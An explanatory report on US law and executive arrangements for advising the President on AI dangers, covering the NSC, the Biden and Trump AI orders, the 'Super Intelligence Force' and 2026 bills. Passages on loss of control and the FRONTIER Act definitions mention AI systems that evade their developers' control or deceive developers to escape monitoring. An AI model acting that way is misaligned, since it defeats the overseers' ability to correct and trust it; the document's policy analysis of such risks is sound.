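# Designating an official by law to advise on AI risks

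## What a statutory adviser is and how advice reaches a head of government

A statutory adviser is an official whom a law requires to advise the head of government on some subject. The United States has several, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, who advises the President on military matters, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the federal intelligence agencies and advises on intelligence. Most people who advise a president or prime minister have no such statutory duty. They advise because the leader gave them the task in an order or chooses to consult them. A legislature makes a designation when it names a post as responsible for advice on a subject, and it could make one for the dangers of artificial intelligence.

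When officials learn that an AI system poses a serious danger, someone may have an obligation to tell the President or prime minister. A Director of National Intelligence who withheld such a warning, for example, would be failing in a legal duty. But an official with a duty to warn can still be denied a hearing unless the post also carries standing, meaning a recognised right to give advice and have it reach the leader or the national security council. The duty and the standing may belong to different people.

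In June 2026, responsibility for AI was spread across the US government. That month the White House issued an executive order on AI and security and a companion memorandum to the national security agencies. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, covers the tasks in both. The Director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury leads work on a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Director of National Intelligence sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI. As the overview describes their roles, none of the six White House offices and ten departments, agencies or groups of agencies it covers has the general job of telling the President about dangers from AI.

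### The National Security Council and the people around it

Before the Second World War, American presidents coordinated security policy largely by themselves. Franklin Roosevelt then ran the war through the military chiefs, a few trusted advisers such as Harry Hopkins, and a personal link to Winston Churchill. Departments also set up many wartime committees. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) notes that in many cases these committees "were not advising the President directly, but were advising his advisers." A scheme for AI advice could easily repeat this defect.

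Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in section 101 of the National Security Act of 1947, now section 3021 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The council's main job is to advise the President, who makes the decisions, on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. It also assesses the country's commitments and risks against its military power, and makes recommendations on security matters that several departments share.

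Congress fixed the core membership of the National Security Council by office: the President, the Vice President, the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and the director of the White House pandemic office, whom Congress added in December 2022. The President may add other officials. On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump added the Attorney General, the Secretary of the Interior, the White House Chief of Staff and the National Security Adviser in *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (White House, 2025).

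Statutory advisers to the council are not members of it. The Congressional Research Service reserves the term for posts that the law designates as principal advisers to the President and the council, and in 2022 it counted two, the DNI and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It says the category is meant to help keep politics out of the military and intelligence advice that goes into decisions. The law creates these advisers through a principal adviser clause, a line of statute that makes one official the "principal adviser" on a subject.

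Such a clause does not by itself entitle the adviser to attend meetings. Under section 101 the President "may" designate the DNI, the Chairman, the Director of National Drug Control Policy and the National Cyber Director to attend, but need not. Trump's 2025 memorandum has the DNI and the Chairman attend "as regular practice", without a vote. It does not list the drug control director or the National Cyber Director as regular attendees or standing invitees.

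The National Security Adviser has the most control over what the council hears, but section 101 does not mention the post. It provides for a civilian executive secretary to head the staff. The President chooses the National Security Adviser without a Senate vote. Some observers want Senate confirmation, so that the adviser would testify to congressional committees as other senior officials do. Others reply that a president is entitled to confidential advice from immediate staff. Congress has discussed the change but not made it. The adviser also need not be a full-time appointee. *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reported that Rubio formally took the post in September 2026 while remaining Secretary of State, an arrangement officials call dual-hatting. He had been acting adviser since May 2025.

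A second council deals with threats at home. Congress created the Homeland Security Council in 2002, and the U.S. Code's *National Homeland Security Council* lists its members as the President, the Vice President, the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense, the Attorney General and anyone else the President designates. The President may convene the two councils jointly. Trump's memorandum goes further by having the NSC itself meet as the Homeland Security Council, with one staff for both. The Homeland Security Adviser is in charge of the agenda for those meetings. An AI-assisted attack on a power company could come before the NSC in either role.

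### How a warning travels upward

If analysts at the National Security Agency tested a new model and found that it could break into well-defended networks without help, the finding would normally go to a policy coordination committee under the 2025 memorandum. These committees are made up of officials at about the level of assistant secretary and chaired by a member of the NSC staff. From there the finding could go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet-level officials and chaired by the National Security Adviser. It could then go to the NSC, with the President presiding.

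The system is designed so that most questions never reach the President. In the Principals Committee, voting attendees try to reach consensus, and they are polled separately on whether the matter needs the President's attention. If one of them thinks it does, the issue goes up to the NSC. The DNI and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs have no vote, so neither can force that step. They also cannot formally propose agenda items. Only voting members may do that, and the National Security Adviser decides whether to accept them. The Director of the National Security Agency does not regularly attend any of the three upper bodies. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, so a warning from the Director would depend a good deal on whether the Secretary of Defense chose to pass it on.

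The memorandum requires the staff who work between senior officials and the President to represent those officials' views and differences "with accuracy and fidelity." A voting member of the Principals Committee who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to object in writing. The final appeal is to the White House Chief of Staff, so the President's own staff settle disputes about the minutes.

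Advice can also take quicker routes, such as a telephone call from a cabinet secretary. The U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence* makes the DNI responsible for ensuring that national intelligence reaches the President, and no committee has to approve it first. Lawyers could argue about whether a test result on an American company's product is "national intelligence," probably when the President urgently needs the result.

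### Statute, order and personal trust

An adviser's position can be based on a statute, an executive order or presidential memorandum, or the leader's personal trust. These bases differ most in what it takes to undo them.

To undo a statute, Congress has to pass another one, and the President has to sign it or two-thirds of each house has to override the veto. A president who dislikes a statutory adviser can stop listening, but the post and its duties remain in law, sometimes for decades. The 1947 Act gave a seat on the NSC to the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, which planned industrial mobilisation. Dwight Eisenhower abolished the board in 1953, using a power, since lapsed, that let presidents reorganise agencies unless Congress objected, but Congress did not remove the chairman from the list of members until 2014. Congress can also set an expiry date in the law. For example,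 a 1988 provision on the drug control director's part in NSC meetings took effect in January 1989 and expired in September 1997.

An order or memorandum lasts until a president signs a different one. Trump's 2025 memorandum, dated the day he took office, revoked Joe Biden's 2021 memorandum on the NSC in a single clause. In 1956 Eisenhower set up a forerunner of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. John F. Kennedy replaced it in 1961, and Richard Nixon reissued the order in 1969. Jimmy Carter abolished the board in 1977 with a one-sentence order, and Ronald Reagan brought it back more than four years later, in 1981. Congress had no part in either decision.

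Access based on personal trust needs no document and ends when the President stops calling. Horizon notes that power in the White House is "somewhat informal and can shift quickly", and cites the recent example of the Treasury, which had very little to do with AI policy six months before it became one of the lead departments. Of the three, only trust guarantees that the President listens to the adviser, because a president can leave a legally required memo unread.

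One person can hold all three. Rubio sits on the NSC by statute as Secretary of State, manages its agenda under a memorandum, and has both jobs because Trump wanted him in them. If Trump lost confidence in him and dismissed him, the next Secretary of State would inherit the seat but not Trump's confidence.

### Nine features of an advisory post

Posts with similar titles can work very differently. Most of the difference comes down to the following.

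- The post itself. Legislators can create a new office, as Congress did with the DNI in 2004, or add the duty to an office that already exists, which makes the holder dual-hatted.
- Where the post sits. An adviser inside the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the President directly, is close to the President and depends on the President's goodwill. One inside a department usually has a secretary in between. Congress expressly keeps the DNI out of the Executive Office.
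- Who appoints. The DNI needs Senate confirmation and must have "extensive national security expertise". The head of the pandemic office needs only the President's appointment, under the U.S. Code.
- The wording of the duty, which covers both the subject and the force of the verb. The pandemic director "shall" serve as principal adviser to the President on pandemic preparedness and response, in the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*. For a special adviser on religious freedom within the NSC staff, Congress wrote only that it was the "sense of Congress" that there should be one, which expresses a wish and binds nobody.
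- Access to meetings. An official may attend by right, by the President's permission, or by an invitation that someone else controls. Voting and the power to propose agenda items are further questions.
- Access to information. The DNI may see all national intelligence that any federal agency collects, unless the President directs otherwise. For AI much of what matters is inside private companies. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter of the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026 raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches.
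- Reports to the legislature. This means whether the official must brief lawmakers, which ones, and how often. In 2018 Congress told the President to designate an NSC employee to coordinate work against foreign influence campaigns, and that employee must brief eight committees at least twice a year. The rest of the NSC staff rarely brief Congress on substance.
- Staff and money. An adviser with no analysts repeats what others supply. The DNI assembles the annual budget for national intelligence. A new AI adviser on the NSC staff would have to fit under the ceiling of 200 professional staff that Congress set in 2016.
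- Removal and vacancy. The law may or may not limit the reasons for dismissal, name a stand-in, or set a deadline for filling the post. Congress gave the President 180 days to designate the coordinator on foreign influence. It set no fixed term for the DNI, though it did bar the DNI from running the Central Intelligence Agency or any other intelligence agency at the same time.

### Which AI dangers the adviser would cover

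The most familiar danger is misuse, where people use a model to break into computer systems or to help make or spread a pathogen. The danger of cyberattack came first, and Horizon attributes the current line-up of offices to that. Some specialists expect a comparable jump in biology, though many doubt it. If it happened, the offices that handle disease outbreaks would take the lead. Another danger is that a foreign rival pulls ahead or builds something the United States does not understand. That is intelligence work and falls to the DNI, Jay Clayton, who also leads the October task force, as reported in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

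Loss of control is harder to assign to an existing official. The term covers cases in which an AI system acts against the instructions of the people running it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This might happen inside an American company, with no foreign government, criminal or pathogen involved. Section 101 mentions officials for intelligence, military advice, drugs, cyber and pandemics, but such a case would fall outside all of those subjects unless the system also broke into a network or leaked instructions for making something dangerous. Officials who heard of one would first have to work out whose job it was to tell the President.

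## The United States from 2023 to 2026: AI advisers chosen by the President

So far presidents, not Congress, have decided who advises them on the dangers of AI. Joe Biden did so through an executive order and a national security memorandum. Donald Trump cancelled the order and assigned the subject to a part-time aide. After the aide left, Trump divided responsibility for AI security among the departments, and in October 2026 he announced on social media a task force under the Director of National Intelligence.

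### Biden's council

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned work to departments, with deadlines. The order also set up an AI Council inside the Executive Office of the President. The Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, a presidential aide who does not need Senate confirmation, chaired it. Its 28 other members included the Secretary of State, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Adviser, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Small Business Administration.

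The council's job was to "coordinate the activities of agencies" so that they made AI policy well and carried it out on time. Biden did not ask it to advise him on risks. Departments were responsible for warning about particular dangers. The Secretary of Homeland Security, for instance, had to draw up a plan for working with other countries on AI risks to critical infrastructure, and then report to the President on the most urgent steps. Council members could send deputies in their place, and a body of that size is probably better at keeping agencies on schedule than at deciding what to tell a president.

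Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, dealt with military and intelligence uses of AI. It required the chief AI officers of the main security departments and intelligence agencies to form a coordination group, chaired jointly by the officers from the Defense Department and the DNI's office. The group's job was mostly to harmonise the rules for buying, testing and using AI on classified and military systems. Another provision, closer to a duty to warn, required the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to report to the President at least once a year on its assessments of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The report, sent through the National Security Adviser, would cover what the assessments had found and whether the risks needed fixing. The first was due within 270 days, in July 2025.

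Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's orders. The AI Council had lasted less than fifteen months.

### A part-time adviser

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which assigned two tasks jointly to his science adviser, the National Security Adviser and a Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He had already picked David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as Special Advisor. The three had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and, within 180 days, write an action plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. Neither task required Sacks to warn the President of anything, though he could do so if Trump was willing to listen.

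Sacks served as a special government employee, a category of staff who may keep an outside job but may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365. He left when his time in the category ran out, according to *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, an explainer in the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista. No law required Trump to replace him. Sacks had gone by early June 2026, and Trump did not name another AI "czar" until October, so there was none for at least four months.

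Sacks kept his influence, however. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel made up mostly of people from outside government. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from a lobbying firm, states that Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June. Horizon also mentions reports that Sacks intervened to delay the order. Neither account gives its source, so these claims about Sacks call for some caution. If they are right, a former official with a seat on an advisory panel influenced the President more than the offices that had drafted the text.

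### June 2026: nine tasks and no adviser

The version that Trump signed is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service divides it into nine tasks led by eight bodies. Only the Treasury leads more than one. The Justice Department must prosecute AI-assisted cybercrime, and the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, must hire more security specialists.

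The order gives the NSC, which Congress created to coordinate security policy, at most a consulting role in one of nine tasks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) names the National Security Adviser among the people whom the Secretary of Homeland Security consults on cyber defence, and the Congressional Research Service lists both the adviser and the council under the matching task. Horizon concludes that the order gives the NSC no role at all, which is close but not quite right. The National Cyber Director's office, which reportedly led much of the drafting, has a part in several tasks.

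On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It gives the National Security Adviser a somewhat larger role, with several documents to review before publication, including a joint strategy on AI security. It gives the Commerce Department no task. The department's testing centre, the renamed AI Safety Institute, had built up working relations with the big developers, and OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency of this kind should evaluate models, not the National Security Agency (NSA). Yet within weeks the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to a particular frontier model using export controls, which neither document had mentioned.

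Under the June order, a company can volunteer a model, and the government then has up to 30 days to examine it before the company passes it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the developer declines, there may be nothing to examine. If the developer agrees, officials run a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the Director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that ignored its operators' instructions, would not qualify on those grounds, because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, to the security of AI against outside threats.

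Once the Director has made the designation, none of the nine tasks, as the Congressional Research Service lists them, requires anyone to tell the President what the tests found. The NSA could report the result through the Secretary of Defense or the DNI, and someone surely would if a model were really alarming, but the order leaves that decision to them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, Trump said he would set up an AI force and appoint a czar, adding, "Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 29 September he hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. Trump called it "morally binding". The same day he ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the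 law allowed. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton in charge.

Clayton had been DNI for two months. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in Trump's first term and was later a federal prosecutor in New York, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The Force reports to Trump and to the White House Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles, rather than through the National Security Adviser or the NSC's committees.

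The White House did not publish a timetable or a list of powers with the announcement. Most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises. The Force has to review AI risks and the existing channels for reporting hacks and breaches, and recommend improvements to the federal response "under existing authorities". Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main vehicle for managing risk. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State, take part as outsiders. The final report to Trump will cover a broad range of topics, including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the cost of excessive regulation.

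The Force has 120 days to report, which makes the report due on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the members adopted the charter at their first official meeting. Counting from the announcement would have made the report due on 1 February.

At that meeting they asked the President's science council for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Of Trump's AI documents and meetings described here, that third category comes closest to addressing loss of control. Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The members also set up three committees. Michael's committee deals with how companies report incidents to the government, Kupor's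 with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's with law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took on the accord. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The Force already had an incident to deal with. During tests between May and August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help the people affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He cited the case as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force's leaders also warned all AI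 companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

Since then, other bodies and the companies have done most of the work. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. On 3 December members of the Force met six companies. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Officials also repeated their judgement that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

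That judgement is a good example of what an adviser on AI risk would produce. It is unclear from the announcement who made it, or whether anyone put it to Trump before the White House published it. The Force has spent its first two months on getting news from companies to officials, but it has announced nothing similar about which news must then go to the President.

### Whether the Director's legal duty covers AI

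As DNI, Clayton was already a statutory adviser, regardless of the Force. Section 102 of the *National Security Act of 1947*, as amended, makes the DNI principal adviser to the President, the NSC and the Homeland Security Council "for intelligence matters related to the national security". If a dangerous AI system counts as such a matter, the United States had a statutory adviser on it throughout this period.

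The answer depends on the definitions in section 3 of the Act. Intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence is information about what foreign governments, organisations or people can do, intend to do or are doing, and about international terrorism. Counterintelligence concerns protection against spying, sabotage and similar activity on behalf of foreigners. The Act also defines a wider term, "national intelligence", which Congress broadened in 2004 when it created the DNI's post. It covers intelligence from any source, gathered inside or outside the country, that concerns more than one agency and involves a threat to the United States, its people or its interests; weapons of mass destruction; or anything else bearing on national or homeland security.

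The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) clearly has to tell the President about some AI dangers, such as a Chinese laboratory building a model that can break into American power stations, or foreign spies stealing the parameters of an American model. It is less clear whether the clause covers an American with no foreign ties who uses an American model to make a pathogen. A lawyer arguing that it does would stress that "includes" leaves the list open, that the definition covers information gathered at home, and that it mentions weapons of mass destruction by name. The counterargument is that these phrases distinguish national intelligence from other intelligence, but do not turn every fact about a threat into intelligence. An explosion at a chemical plant threatens people and may bear on homeland security, but nobody would expect the DNI to be the President's principal adviser on it.

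The reply seems to me the better reading of the text, especially for loss of control inside an American company. When Anthropic's agents sent faulty forms to an American department, no foreign government or terrorist was behind it. Clayton could act because Trump had put him in charge of the Force. A DNI without that second job would have had no clear legal duty even to mention the episode.

It is less clear whether test results from the NSA count as national intelligence. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so whatever it learns from testing a model is arguably intelligence. But it also protects government networks, and under the June order it would be examining a product that an American company had handed over voluntarily. A president could settle the matter in practice by telling the DNI to treat such results as national intelligence, but a later president could reverse the instruction.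 Congress may also not want the DNI to become much more involved in domestic affairs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision to limit domestic activities at the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of Clayton's office.

### How the posts compare

Clayton's position is the strongest of the three main arrangements on the features that distinguish advisory posts, but nearly all of its strength comes from the job he already had.

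| Feature | White House AI Council | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | Chair of the Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | New council of existing officials | New post | Extra duty for the DNI |
| Place | Executive Office of the President | White House | White House task force; the DNI's own office is outside the Executive Office |
| Appointment | Went with the job of Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy | President alone | President alone; the Senate confirmed Clayton only as DNI |
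| Duty | Coordinate agencies | Review Biden's policies, help write a plan | Coordinate agencies, report within 120 days |
| NSC meetings | No right to attend | No right to attend | Regular attendance without a vote, as DNI |
| Information | Whatever members brought | No special right | National intelligence, as DNI; company reports under a voluntary accord |
| Reports to Congress | None in the order | None in the order | None announced |
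| Staff and money | No separate budget in the order | No separate budget in the order | None announced |
| End | Trump revoked the order | Permitted working days ran out | 120 days, unless Trump extends it |

The row on duty matters most for warnings. Trump gave the Force the task of ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and also of protecting Americans. The Mint opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes another part of Clayton's job, which is making plans to respond to "SI-enabled threats". Clayton sees no conflict between leading and protecting. He told the Wall Street Journal that coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries". That may be true of foreign threats, but it is less obviously true of a model that its American developer cannot control. Trump might then need advice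 to have the developer stop, which an official whose success depends on winning the race would find hard to give. A principal adviser clause for AI risk alone would at least separate the two jobs.

Dual-hatting also divides Clayton's time, since he runs the intelligence agencies, chairs the Force and shares the work on the accord. But congressional committees already question the DNI on intelligence and can ask him about AI when they do, an opportunity they did not have with Sacks, who was a White House aide.

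### Authority and speed

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the choice of Clayton and said that AI needed "serious, sustained attention at the highest levels of government." But he complained that nobody outside the White House knew what authority the role had, or whether it included writing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, said that the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

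Warner has had a partial answer from the charter and the first meeting. The Force works under existing authorities, so it gives Clayton no new powers. Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against wrongdoing. Standards for advanced models are a topic for the final report, and model reviews remain with the agencies that Trump named in June. Clayton does have the President's backing and can call a meeting that companies will attend, which matters a good deal for as long as Trump supports him.

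The administration publicly defends this approach mainly by arguing against regulation. Trump says that prosecutors and the civil courts can already deal with bad conduct. Kupor argues that a slowdown at home would not stop rival countries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, though he also wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself. Clayton expects rules to grow out of dialogue with the industry, as risk models did between banks and the Federal Reserve. These are not arguments against a statutory adviser, because a law requiring somebody to warn the President would not delay the release of any model.

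A better argument is that the President can act faster than Congress. Within eleven days of its announcement, the Force had a charter, committees and a commissioned study. Congress would have needed months to pass a bill and fund an office, and the Senate would probably have wanted time to question the nominee. Presidents can also reassign work as the technology changes, as Trump did when he gave the Treasury a leading role after AI systems suddenly became good at finding flaws in the software that banks depend on. Legislators writing a statute in 2025 might well have assigned the work to the wrong department.

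This flexibility has led to gaps, such as the months after Sacks left. Those months included the June order and the export controls on a frontier model. Several senior officials were working on AI at the time, so Trump had advice, but no single person had the job of bringing it to him. Another gap could open in February. The charter lets Trump extend the Force or hand its functions to an agency. If he does neither, Clayton's legal duty to advise him will again cover only intelligence.

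## AI posts that Congress has created or proposed

As of early December 2026, Congress has not given any named official a duty to advise the President and the NSC on threats from AI. If the Super Intelligence Force lapses in February 2027 and Trump does not reassign its work, no current statute would require another official to take it over. The closest attempt is a bill that Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 9 October, five days after Trump announced the Force. It would create a Senate-confirmed "principal adviser" to the President on the subject. Most of the other AI bills of 2026 would create or strengthen a regulator, an official who sets binding rules for companies. In nearly all of them, the regulator would answer to a department head.

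### Posts that already exist

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. It directs the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, to appoint the director of a National AI Initiative Office, and the Senate has no vote on the appointment. The director's staff support the committees that coordinate federal AI research, act as a contact point for people outside government and run public outreach, but the director has no duty to warn anyone.

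The same Act gives a duty to "advise the President" on AI to a committee. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories. The committee advises on the Initiative, a programme of research, training and standards, including whether it adequately addresses safety and security. After its first report, the committee must report to the President at least every three years. A panel of part-time outsiders on that schedule can comment on research priorities, but it could not bring the President a test result from the previous week.

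The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has the strongest existing duty to advise. Richard Nixon abolished an earlier science office in 1973, and Congress responded with a 1976 law that created the present one. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The law requires the director to advise the President on the scientific and technological aspects of matters of national concern, including national security. The director must also advise the National Security Council on science and technology that bear on national security, but only when the council asks.

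AI is a technology, so advising on a new model that could break into well-defended networks would fall within the director's job. But the job covers all of science, from medical research to space, and the duty to advise the NSC applies only on request. The director also has no laboratory for testing models and no legal right to see what companies know about theirs. In 2022, the Congressional Research Service did not count the post among the NSC's two statutory advisers.

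The post that Congress created to advise the President on science also stood empty for almost two years under Trump. Barack Obama's director, John Holdren, left in January 2017. Trump did not nominate a successor until the summer of 2018, and the Senate confirmed the nominee, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, in January 2019. In the meantime, Michael Kratsios, then the deputy chief technology officer, was in effect the office's most senior member. It is hard to say what advice Trump missed, since staff kept working and he could consult any scientist he liked. The 1976 law set no deadline for a nomination, so the delay did not break it.

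Kratsios now holds the post. A U.S. Senate hearing record lists him as both director and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. Congress created the director's post, and the Senate confirmed him to it. The assistant title is a staff rank that Trump gave him and can take away. It probably matters more day to day, because it marks him as one of the President's own aides.

Congress has gone furthest in addressing the most speculative AI dangers in a law about the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee studies systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental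 work. It proposes how the department should adopt and govern such systems and limit their risks. It reports to the defence committees in Congress and expires at the end of 2027. It has no duty to report to the President or advise him. The Vice Chairman could pass its findings to the Chairman, who advises the President by law, but only on military matters.

The civilian body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an even weaker legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that CAISI, the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute, had no formal authorisation from Congress. A Secretary of Commerce could therefore rename it again or close it. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump's movement, urged Congress in *Building AI Readiness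 in the U.S. Government* (2026) to authorise the centre, protect its mission from political turnover and give it ways to influence other agencies.

### Proposals from 2021 to 2025

Proposals for a White House technology post predate the current alarm about AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress had set up, recommended a technology competitiveness council under the Vice President, with an assistant to the President running it day to day. A 2022 bill would have created such an assistant. Presidents choose their assistants without a Senate vote, so the holder would have had a legal title but no more independence than any other aide. An adviser on competitiveness also has to worry about falling behind China, and would consider the dangers of an American model only when they interfered with that work.

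Congress did not pass the bill, and later proposals focused on regulation. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model laws in 2024 and 2025 for a new agency that would regulate the most powerful AI systems. The President would appoint its administrator with the Senate's consent, and the laws would limit officials' financial ties to the industry. They also included emergency powers for the President. Because only the President could declare an AI emergency, the administrator would be the obvious person to explain to the President that one exists.

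Senator Mitt Romney's bill of December 2024 had a narrower purpose, which was to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, according to the American Institute of Physics's record *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. The bill's stated purpose did not include advising the President. Its findings, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, concern AI that helps people develop biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. One Republican, two Democrats and an independent co-sponsored it. Romney introduced it on 19 December, two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no chance of passing.

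### The Commerce Department bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have produced the most detailed plans for a federal AI regulator. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump's order on AI security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the draft would give CAISI a legal basis, $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint CAISI's director.

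The director would oversee voluntary standards and also have regulatory power. Staff would write guidelines, test models and license the private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that large developers would have to hire. Developers would report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This work would make the director one of the best-informed people in government on dangerous models, but the summary lists no report to the President. Biden's 2024 memorandum had required one every year from the same testing body.

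A separate bill on the centre, H.R. 9363, ranks its director even lower. In the June version from the House Science Committee (2026), the Secretary, "acting through the Under Secretary", appoints the director. This leaves two officials between the director, who runs the tests, and the White House. The director must be qualified to provide "advice and leadership", but the phrase refers to running the centre's own work.

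Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill drops the centre and gives most of the centre's powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would make the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary, as with the centre's director in the draft.

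The definitions in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) come closer to a usable account of AI danger than anything in current law. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

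- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. The term also covers "loss of control", which the definitions do not explain further, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The bill would make an official responsible for hearing about a loss of control inside an American company, a job that no existing official clearly has.

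That official's position would have a weak legal basis. The LessWrong article *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position. The bill has no section establishing the office, no money for it and no special power to hire experts, though several sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The president appoints every other under secretary in the department, and the Senate confirms them. According to the article, the drafters moved duties over from a centre director whom the Secretary was always going to appoint, and did not reconsider the method of appointment. This explanation seems likely, and the drafters could still fix the problem.

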